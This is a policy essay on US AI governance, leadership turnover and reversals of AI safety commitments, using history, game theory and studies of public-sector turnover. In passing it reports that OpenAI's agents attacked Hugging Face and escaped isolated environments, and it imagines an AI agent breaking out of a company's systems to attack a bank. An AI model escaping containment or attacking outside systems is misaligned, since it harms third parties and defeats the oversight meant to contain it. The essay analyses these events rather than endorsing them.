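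The new body also absorbed an AI task force that the administration had created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials may therefore coordinate both cases against people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that try to regulate it. An official who does both could find it awkward to argue that a state's safety rule is unnecessary while prosecuting a company for neglecting the precaution it requires, though the two jobs don't strictly conflict.

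On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Weiss summarised good practice as limiting what AI agents may do, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent testing. The guidance creates no new legal duty, but prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek, so lawyers will probably advise companies to follow the guidance. This gives Justice some influence over safety practice, although the testers work at Commerce. If the testers and the prosecutors disagree about what counts as adequate testing, companies have a stronger incentive to satisfy the prosecutors.

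### Coordination and its critics

The case for coordination is strong. A developer that finds a serious flaw may have to deal with Commerce, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Pentagon. OpenAI had a similar problem when Lutnick demanded more sign-offs for GPT-5.6. A single chair could tell companies whom to call and make departments share what they know.

Clayton's own office is a precedent for coordinating agencies. Congress created it in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission found that the CIA and the FBI had failed to share what they knew about some of the hijackers. But its power to coordinate is limited, because most intelligence agencies belong to other departments and directors have often struggled to overrule a defense secretary. Clayton's Force could have the same problem with Hegseth or Lutnick.

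Critics worry instead that the Force will coordinate around the wrong aim. Clayton, who had rejected a pause before Trump appointed him, has argued that "the risk of not being first is high", a natural concern for someone whose agencies watch foreign rivals. Kupor spent years as a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, is a major backer of the campaign for light regulation. These backgrounds could make some objections less likely to come up, though they don't prove that anyone's judgement is biased. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI.

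Clayton defends the combination of aims by comparing AI with aviation, where he says America "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". That is a fair description of the early decades, but in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission. It had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Both arrangements lasted for decades, so combining the aims isn't unworkable, but people eventually stopped trusting it.

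### Who should hold the bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission had itself begun amid a dispute with the War Department, which wanted to keep the atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge of the American nuclear programme, and the commission received the bombs when it took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The act also allowed the president to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he chose.

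The change of owner quickly exposed a hidden problem. The new commissioners inspected the stockpile, and on 3 April they reported to President Truman that the supply of bombs was very small and that none was assembled. For secrecy, they left the number blank in the written report and told him it in person. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded in his diary that it was "quite a shock". An organisation that inherits a problem has a good reason to report it early, because it will share the blame if it waits.

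In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give atomic weapons to the military. He argued that a sudden war might leave no time for a handover, and that the people who would use the bombs needed practice in handling them. Lilienthal thought civilian custody protected the president's control. Truman refused. According to Lilienthal, he told the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon", because it would kill women, children and unarmed people.

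This seems to support Krasner's view, since a president who cared about the issue imposed his choice on a powerful department, but over the next five years control shifted toward the military anyway. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the Air Force send bombs without their nuclear cores to bases abroad. In April 1951, when he feared that the war might spread, he gave the Air Force nine cores. In September 1952 he accepted the principle that the military should hold the weapons kept overseas and some of those at home. President Eisenhower went further in June 1953 and transferred enough cores to match the bombs already deployed abroad. By the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile.

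Some of this was reasonable, since a slow handover had become more dangerous once the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949. But the military could ask again after each refusal, and every crisis strengthened its case. A civilian agency that held a powerful AI model could expect the same pressure. For its control to last, the law would need to do more than let the president transfer the model when he likes.

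### When rivalry exposes risks, and when nobody acts

The 1947 report shows rivalry at its most useful, because the commissioners could inspect the bombs themselves and report directly to the president, and they had little to gain from hiding what they found. A rival department without those advantages adds much less. If Commerce and the NSA test a model separately, each may find what the other missed or played down, but the second test mostly adds expense if both depend on one White House office for access and for permission to report.

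Rivalry can also give departments a reason to withhold information. An agency that expects another to take over its work may keep its findings to itself, and one that fears blame may leave it to another agency to give an awkward warning. This reluctance to give warnings can get worse as more agencies become involved.

Suppose several agencies receive the same warning and any one of them could deal with it. Acting costs an agency 1, in staff time and the risk of being wrong. If nobody acts, each agency suffers a loss of 5. A single responsible agency would act, because 1 is less than 5. When N identical agencies decide separately, each is tempted to leave it to the others. Let q be the probability that any one of them does nothing. An agency is indifferent between acting and waiting when

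5 × qᴺ⁻¹ = 1

so the probability that nobody acts is

qᴺ = (1/5)ᴺᐟ⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾

In one example of the volunteer's dilemma, a problem the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named in 1985, the chance that no agency acts is 4 per cent with two agencies, 9 per cent with three and almost 15 per cent with six. Real agencies can talk to one another, which helps, but in the first hours after an incident each may assume that another has taken charge.

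The government can fix this without merging the departments. For each kind of incident, it can name one agency that must act and explain itself if it doesn't, while leaving the others free to investigate and report. Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That could preserve useful rivalry, provided the division also settles who has to act when an incident concerns several agencies. For example, if an AI agent breaks out of a company's systems and attacks a bank, that could concern the Treasury, CISA, the FBI and Commerce at once.

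## What happens to safety when leaders change

A change of leader can affect the attention, money and staff that safety work receives, even if every written rule stays the same. Both companies and governments have this problem. For example, a government can decide in advance which agency must act when an AI agent attacks a bank, but the official who accepted that duty may have left by the time an attack happens.

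### How a change at the top reaches safety work

Some of a safety team's protections are unwritten. A chief executive may have promised the team's head to hear his objections before each launch, or to give him more computing power when he needs it. She keeps her word partly because she will need his trust again. Her successor didn't make these promises and may not know about them.

People who leave also take knowledge with them. A test procedure lists what to measure, but its author may be the only person who remembers the near miss that prompted it or knows which reassuring results to distrust. A new leader who doesn't know why a slow check exists may see it as waste.

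New leaders also tend to bring in people they trust and to fund projects they can claim as their own. Safety work is vulnerable to both tendencies because it succeeds when incidents don't happen. A leader who cuts a safety team and then sees no incidents for a year may conclude that the cut was right.

The effects can begin before a leader goes. Suppose that cutting a safety programme saves 10 now and causes expected harm of 4 in each of the next five years. A leader who cares only about harm during her own time in the job will keep the programme if she is sure to stay for all five years, since she would face harm of 20. If she is leaving after two years, she would face only 8, so she cuts it. If she doesn't know when she will leave, and s is her chance of surviving each year, the harm she expects to face is

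4 × (s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵)

This comes to 10.8 if s is 0.8, so she keeps the programme, but to 7.8 if s is 0.7, so she cuts it. A leader can therefore neglect safety just because her position is insecure.

The threat of removal affects a leader's decisions differently if it depends on what she does. A leader who expects the board to discover that she has cut a safety programme, and to dismiss her for it, has a reason to keep the programme. Boards therefore gain more from a credible threat to dismiss an executive for neglecting safety than from a general readiness to replace her.

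Removing a bad leader can also greatly improve safety. In the earlier example, half of executives were lax and approved 35 per cent of unsafe models, while the careful half approved 5 per cent. Replacing a lax executive with one chosen at random lowers the expected approval rate for unsafe models from 35 to 20 per cent. But a board that can tell lax executives from careful ones only 70 per cent of the time will sometimes dismiss a careful one, so its dismissals lower the rate only from 26 to 20 per cent on average. If the upheaval adds six points in the first year, replacing the executive brings no average benefit until the second year.

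### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Leaders often lose their jobs because things are going badly. Suppose a company averages 10 safety incidents a year, but chance moves the number between 5 and 15. If the board dismisses the head of safety after a year with 15, the next year will probably be better whoever takes over, and the successor will get credit for luck. A change of leader can also look more harmful than it is. A company already in decline may keep declining under a new leader who did nothing to cause it, and a good leader may resign because she sees trouble coming.

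Researchers look for changes of leader whose timing is unrelated to performance. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked at the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and studied 57 who died in office from natural causes or in accidents. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

Growth fluctuates anyway, so they tested whether it changed by more than usual. Let J be the variance of the changes in growth around these deaths, divided by the variance that chance alone would produce. If leaders don't matter, J should be about 1. If they do, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is roughly

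θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is the typical size of the yearly fluctuations and T is the number of years on each side of the death. With σ at 6 percentage points, T at 5 and J at 1.31, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a great deal for one person. (The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to her successor's.)

On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader's death, because some successors did better and others did worse. The estimated effect, in either direction, was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and largest where the ruler faced no parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but they had few deaths of democratic leaders to study and could have missed a modest effect.

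### What close elections reveal

Very close elections offer another nearly random source of change. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party had barely lost with others where it had barely won. Where the party changed, the new one replaced staff across several public services, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. In a 2018 draft covering about 2,500 municipalities in the 2008 election and 3,100 in 2012, Akhtari and colleagues estimated that the replacement rate rose by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 for teachers. They describe the loss in test scores as about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms.

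The draft also gives good reasons to think that staff disruption caused the fall in scores. Scores fell whether the new party was on the left or the right, and municipalities with a new party spent a larger share of their budgets on education for a while. The new headmasters had less experience, but this explained only part of the fall. Staff also reported less training and less collaboration. The strongest evidence is that nothing changed at schools outside the mayor's control in the same municipalities.

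Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian finding but found no effect on test scores when he applied the same method to Chile. In Indonesian villages, new leaders improved services, which *It Takes a Village Election* attributes to officials who had fewer ties to the old village elite and spent more time with citizens. Whether turnover helps or harms may depend on whether it removes a settled group that has stopped listening or people who were doing their jobs well.

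Harm can also begin while the old leader is still in office. In *Turnover*, Toral (2024) studied Brazilian mayors who narrowly lost. Before the winners took over, temporary employees lost their jobs and healthcare services declined. This fits the idea that departing leaders care less about later harm, although the mayors may also have had political reasons to reshuffle their staff.

### Experience inside the organisation

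*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared 614 US federal programmes under 245 bureau chiefs. The Bush administration had scored each programme out of 100 for its design, planning, management and results. Programmes under political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those under career officials. Programmes whose chief had previously worked in the bureau scored 4 to 5 points higher, and each additional 10 months a chief had spent in the job was associated with 2 to 2.5 more points. Appointees had more education and more business experience, but neither was associated with better scores overall.

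Lewis's study is correlational. Presidents may give appointees the hardest programmes, and chiefs may stay longer because they are successful. Lewis adjusted for the size and type of each programme and tested whether the way chiefs were chosen distorted the result, but he could not rule out every hidden difference. Programmes run by chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House did score better on one part of the assessment, clarity of purpose and design, so a newcomer who understands politics can be useful to a technical agency.

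### Chief executives and deaths in hospitals

Hospitals are a closer comparison because they are complex and their mistakes can kill. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, followed chief executives who moved between public hospitals in England, which had 4,500 employees on average. Chief executives mostly did not bring consistent improvements in clinical results or finances from one hospital to the next, although hospitals paid some of them persistently more than others. Some evidence suggested that their effects depended on their time in the job and their fit with the hospital. Many of those who moved did not stay long.

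A Chilean reform had a much larger effect. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) finds that competitive recruitment and better pay for the heads of public hospitals reduced deaths by 8 per cent. The reform replaced doctors without management training with people who had studied management, and the gains came from hospitals that recruited better candidates. Changing leaders can therefore save lives if the method of choosing them improves. The English evidence suggests that moving the same pool of executives around does much less.

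Turnover among the staff who treat patients may matter too. Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024), in *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, examined monthly records from 148 English hospital organisations over nine years. When nurse turnover was one standard deviation higher, there were 35 more deaths within 30 days of admission per 100,000 admissions. The same rise in senior doctor turnover was associated with 14 more deaths. The study adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for staff numbers, but something else, such as working conditions suddenly getting worse, could have both driven nurses away and harmed patients.

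### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, the team's share would shrink as the company's total computing power grew. If the total doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

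Sutskever lost his board seat that November after helping to dismiss Sam Altman. He and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company repeatedly refused its requests.

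OpenAI's promise of computing power, the departures, Leike's complaint and the end of the team are all on record. We can only infer that the leadership crisis reduced the team's computing power. Sutskever was a co-founder, and his loss of standing with Altman could easily have weakened the team's claim to it. But without figures for what the team received before and after November 2023, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped keeping its promise because of the crisis or had never kept it.

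In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This was broader than the original pledge, which was for research on systems that did not yet exist, because a company can count much of its ordinary product testing as safety work.

Safety research at OpenAI continued after the team was dissolved. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, but that August he left for Anthropic, where Leike was already leading similar research. OpenAI therefore lost knowledge that a competitor gained. This is less harmful to the world than losing the knowledge altogether, but it doesn't help with the models OpenAI was building. The company also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. By 2026 OpenAI had new monitoring systems and required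 safety reviews before internal use, so the number of dissolved teams is a poor measure of how much safety work a company does.

### Departures at xAI and Anthropic

In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, had left in the weeks before a scandal over Grok, the company's AI model. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The departures may have weakened the safeguards, but CNN's source also said that Elon Musk had long objected to restrictions on Grok. If so, his attitude may have caused both the departures and the weak safeguards, and the images might have appeared even if all three had stayed.

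xAI restricted the editing of images of real people later that month, after regulators in several countries had begun investigating. In February former employees told The Verge that the company hardly had a safety organisation any more. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. That can be true in a company with strong habits, but it leaves nobody whose career depends on finding problems. xAI's chief executive had not changed, so this case shows at most what happens when safety staff leave a leader who remains.

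Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions, but did not accuse the company of a specific failure. Other teams at Anthropic also worked on safety, and his resignation alone is not evidence that its models became less safe. Departures from one company can also fill gaps at another. Also in February, OpenAI recruited someone from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, responsible for its work on catastrophic risks.

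### Four heads of the testing institute

The government's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. Two more directors started and left in 2026, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

Testing continued through the changes in leadership. The centre added new agreements with companies in May 2026, weeks after one director's abrupt removal, but it stopped publishing its safety research. This may be because technical staff can carry on with agreed tests without a settled director, whereas publishing awkward findings takes someone with enough standing to defend them. The administration's preferences could explain the halt in publication equally well, since a long-serving director might have received the same instructions.

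Short tenures also give developers less reason to share more than their written agreements require, because a company that negotiates testing terms with one director can't be sure that the next will honour them. There is no public evidence that companies have held anything back for this reason.

### From Sacks to Clayton

The post of AI adviser was vacant for more than six months, from David Sacks's departure in March 2026 until Jay Clayton's appointment in October. The title is informal, and the handover changed less than it might seem. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* reports that Sacks continues to advise the president, as does Jensen Huang. Sacks had already left the post when he made the call that preceded May's cancelled signing.

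Sacks is a technology investor, while Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and has never worked in the technology industry. Clayton may therefore have fewer financial interests in the outcome, but he will probably rely more on other people to tell him what a model can do. His Force also has a broader public role. KUNR reports that Trump asked it to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

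The two advisers are close on policy, since neither wants new regulation. This suggests that the president's own views matter more than who advises him, but he chose both men, so their agreement can't show what an adviser who disagreed with him might achieve. The Force had not reported by early December, and it is too soon to say whether the handover has affected safety.

### How far the evidence transfers

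None of these studies gives a number that anyone could apply to an AI project. Growth and test scores change gradually, and researchers can measure them every year or two, but the worst AI accidents would be rare. Suppose that changing leaders doubles a company's chance of a serious accident in the following year, from 1 to 2 per cent. Over 50 such changes, the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.5 to 1, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck.

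The reasons behind the results are more likely to transfer. In Brazil, a new mayor's party harmed only the schools whose staff it could replace. A new chief executive who can dismiss the whole safety team has similar power, and a team of 20 specialists is harder to rebuild than a school. Jones and Olken's results for autocracies similarly suggest that a change of leader is a bigger gamble at a company controlled by its founder than at one where others can restrain the executive. But the successor could also be much better, which matters if the founder is reckless.

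The English hospitals are a reason not to exaggerate the effect of a change in leadership. Large organisations have routines that can outlast several chief executives, and everyday testing at an AI company with thousands of employees may be equally steady. The few decisions that one person makes, such as whether to delay a release, are more likely to change when that person is replaced.

Outsiders could learn more about how a new leader affects safety by tracking measures that change often. For the year before and the year after each change of leader, they could compare how many safety staff leave, how much computing power safety research receives and how many planned tests the company skips. Comparing these figures with those of similar companies that kept their leaders would reduce the effect of chance. Companies currently publish almost none of these figures.

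## What policy reversals do to safety work

A new leader can weaken safety work without changing any written rules, and rules can change under the same leader, sometimes several times in a year. People who have designed tests, hired staff or bought equipment to comply with one rule then have to decide whether to trust the next. However, a project that never changed its rules would be stuck with whatever the people who wrote them believed at the time.

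### Learning and erratic change

A company may raise the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If it can point to new evidence, such as a test result or an accident, it has probably learned something. It should also follow a procedure it announced beforehand, so that the people affected can see the change coming and object, and it should publish its reasons so that outsiders can check the evidence.

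A policy change is erratic if it rests on neither new evidence nor an announced procedure. Publishing reasons for it doesn't make it less erratic, since anyone can write a justification afterwards. These three tests (evidence, procedure and published reasons) apply to how a rule changed. They don't show whether the new rule is better, because an erratic change can improve a bad rule by luck and a careful review can reach the wrong answer.

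The tests are harder to apply after an election, because a new government may reverse a policy on the basis of different values rather than new evidence, and voters may have chosen it for those values. If it promised the reversal during the campaign, people at least had notice and a chance to vote against it.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explained why some governments change their policies easily and others hardly at all. AI policies can be placed on a line from 0, no restrictions on developers, to 1, the strictest rules anyone proposes. Each veto player has a favourite point on the line and accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to that point.

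Suppose the players' favourite points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the current rule is at 0.4. The player at 0.2 blocks anything stricter, and the other two block anything laxer. No rule between 0.2 and 0.8 can change, for the same reason. A rule outside that range can move, but not far. If it starts at 0.1, the player at 0.2 will accept only points between 0.1 and 0.3, because 0.3 is as far from her favourite point as 0.1 is.

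The middle player makes no difference, because one of the outer two would block any change she would block. Stability therefore depends on how far apart the players are as well as how many there are. Three players at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would protect only a narrow band of rules.

When one person decides policy, she sets it at the point she prefers. If someone who prefers 0.8 replaces someone who prefers 0.2, policy moves by 0.6, and it moves again whenever the decider changes her mind. American executive orders work much like this. In May 2026, President Trump dropped an order on the day he was due to sign it.

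Stability also preserves bad rules. Suppose new evidence persuades all three players that the rules should be stricter by 0.1, so their favourite points move to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A rule at 0.4 still can't change, because it is stricter than one of them wants. That is a serious drawback for a technology whose dangers people understand poorly when they write the first rules.

### Promises that become costly to keep

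Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a different source of instability in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when someone makes it may no longer be best once others have acted, even if nobody's aims have changed. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build flood defences there. But if enough people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

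A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness, because a company can benefit from making it and later benefit from breaking it. Suppose a pledge earns a company trust worth 10, and the company has a 20 per cent chance of ever having to pause, which would lose it 40. The expected loss is only 8, so a sincere company makes the pledge. If a dangerous model then makes a pause necessary, the company loses 40 by keeping the promise and perhaps 15 in trust by breaking it. It breaks the promise, even though it meant it at the time. Once outsiders understand this, they stop giving much credit for such pledges.

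The promise would hold if breaking it meant losing more than 40, for instance through legal penalties. It would also hold if pausing meant losing less than 15, which is more likely when rivals pause too.

### Investing under a rule that may not last

The prospect of a reversal can affect safety spending before any rule changes. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and saves its owner 30 a year, in penalties or lost contracts, for as long as a rule lasts. If the discount rate is 5 per cent and q is the yearly chance that the government abolishes the rule, the safeguard is worth

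30 / (0.05 + q)

The savings are worth 600 if there is no risk of reversal and 200 if the risk is 10 per cent a year. At 25 per cent they are worth 100, which just covers the cost of the safeguard. If the risk is higher, a company that cares only about these savings won't build it.

Even a profitable safeguard may be worth postponing. Suppose an election in a year has an even chance of ending the rule, and the rule will be permanent if it survives. Building the safeguard now is worth about 214 to the company after costs. Waiting a year is worth about 238, because although the company loses the first 30 in savings, it pays for the safeguard only if the rule survives. The company therefore waits, and the public goes without the safeguard for a year.

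American wind power shows how strongly the threat of a policy reversal can affect investment. A federal tax credit for wind farms was due to expire at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it at the last moment. Developers installed about 13 gigawatts of new capacity that year and about 1 gigawatt the next. Investors clearly took the threat seriously, although part of the fall came from developers rushing to finish projects early, and a subsidy differs from a safety rule.

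Policy reversals affect a company less if it has its own reasons for safety. If the safeguard also saves the company 2 a year whatever the law says, perhaps by preventing accidents, it breaks even at a 45 per cent risk of reversal instead of 25 per cent. If it saves 5 a year, it pays for itself without any rule. Reversals therefore do most harm to safeguards that protect the public more than the company, such as tests of whether a model could help strangers build a weapon.

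### Biden's Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, developers had to tell the government about plans to train such models, explain how they would limit the hazards and share the results of tests for dangers such as cyberattack and self-replication. She calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at advanced AI development, but says it never required companies to run particular tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but never completed the regulation.

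Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

The revocation fails the evidence test because the administration cited nothing it had learned from the companies' reports. But it was a predictable political reversal rather than an erratic one, because a president may revoke an earlier order, the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal this one, and the administration published its reasons, though only in general terms.

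Because the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI was predictable, companies would have had little reason to invest in complying after the November 2024 election. The direct loss was probably small, because few models, if any, had crossed the order's reporting threshold by then. The voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the order, which fits the idea that companies keep safeguards they have their own reasons to want. But when Trump set up a voluntary scheme in June 2026, officials lacked more than a year of compulsory reports that could have helped them judge new models.

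### Nvidia's chip exports to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits on exports to China that Biden's officials had set in October 2023. The chip was in effect an investment in complying with those limits. The table shows the main changes that followed.

| Date | Change | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 sales restricted | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the chip to China |
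| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia says that officials have promised to grant licences |
| August 2025 | Payment added | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed | Approved customers only, with 25 per cent for the government |
| January 2026 | Formal rule for the H200 | Case-by-case licences, testing in the US, and volume limited to half of US sales |
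| November 2026 | Remote use of American chips by Chinese companies in question | The White House orders an end to it; Trump says within hours that he has yet to decide |

The April restriction led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips and components it could no longer use. Officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the renewed sales, saying that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip and that the US wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earths. By December the government was willing to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure used in the export rules.

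By these tests, the changes of 2025 were mostly erratic. If officials had learned something between April and December that made a much stronger chip safe to sell, they didn't publish it. Supporters of the sales argued that the Chinese company Huawei was catching up, which is relevant evidence, but much of Huawei's progress was already visible in April. The procedure was no better, since the public learned of the first two changes from Nvidia and of the H200 decision from Trump's social media account. The Commerce Department didn't publish a proper rule until January.

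The best defence of the reversals is that Trump was bargaining. A president negotiating over tariffs and minerals may gain from being able to tighten or relax a control quickly. But if a control changes with trade talks, no one can infer from it how dangerous the government thinks the chip is. A chipmaker considering whether to add location tracking to help officials enforce the controls could not know whether the controls would last.

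Buyers also adapt to policy reversals. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The officials had long wanted China to make its own chips, so it is hard to say how much the American reversals contributed.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outran safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed exceptions to this pledge only in an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger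 threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company keeps its existing safeguards but treats the most demanding future ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

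Anthropic (2026) explained the same day that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a large laboratory trial had not settled whether they were dangerous. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

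The change passes the evidence test, but with a reservation. Anthropic had learned a lot about the limits of its tests, but its main argument for the change was that a pause would let careless rivals take the lead, and it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he was mainly correcting design flaws. He did not think that current models had become high-risk or that the prospects for regulation had recently changed.

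Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how a pledge can affect safety work. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic's researchers to prioritize classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. Building them was an ambitious but achievable target. The next level seemed to require protecting models from theft by foreign governments, which he thought impossible within a couple of years without something close to a pause. He says staff lost their sense of urgency and felt great pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next threshold, because crossing it could force the company to stop. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgement as a result. He has an interest in defending the policy's rewrite, but the admission embarrasses his employer, which makes it more credible.

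The timing fits the theory of time inconsistency. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, the threshold that would trigger a new set of duties, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic was not simply reacting to this model. The long preparation also makes it unlikely that the cause was the Pentagon's ultimatum about military use, which came on the same day as the new policy.

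Anthropic also followed its procedure. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the trust has no veto, and the company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. By May 2026 the company had issued eight versions in less than three years, four of them within about three months, and had given reasons for each. One of these revisions gave the trust the power to approve the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports.

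Dropping the pledge was therefore not erratic, but a change that passes all three tests can still damage trust. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it, because they prefer honesty about limits to a pledge that the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that some of the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

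Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would still delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

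Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He may still be right, since Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required this delay. But the company accepted a delay that it had declined to promise in advance. The delay may also have cost less than the company feared, as its shares rose almost 16 per cent that day, though other news could have moved them.

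The people who begin a voluntary delay can also end it. Amodei also called for laws that would block companies from training or releasing models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would resemble the pledge Anthropic dropped, but they would also bind its American rivals, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping it.

### OpenAI's framework before and after Hugging Face

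OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. The company published the new text and explained the changes, but it didn't name a rival that had already released such a model. Like Anthropic's later argument, the clause was based on a forecast about competitors.

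The changes of August 2026 rested on much firmer evidence. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and its new Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the attack was only one of the reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the main lesson was that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

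OpenAI does less well on procedure because it changed its practices before its written rules. That is sensible in an emergency, since waiting for a new document would have left the old safeguards in place. But in the meantime, outsiders could judge the company only against rules it was already replacing.

Even a justified policy change interrupts work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not resume paused work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The paused work included cyber research, so the stricter rules may also have delayed some defensive research.

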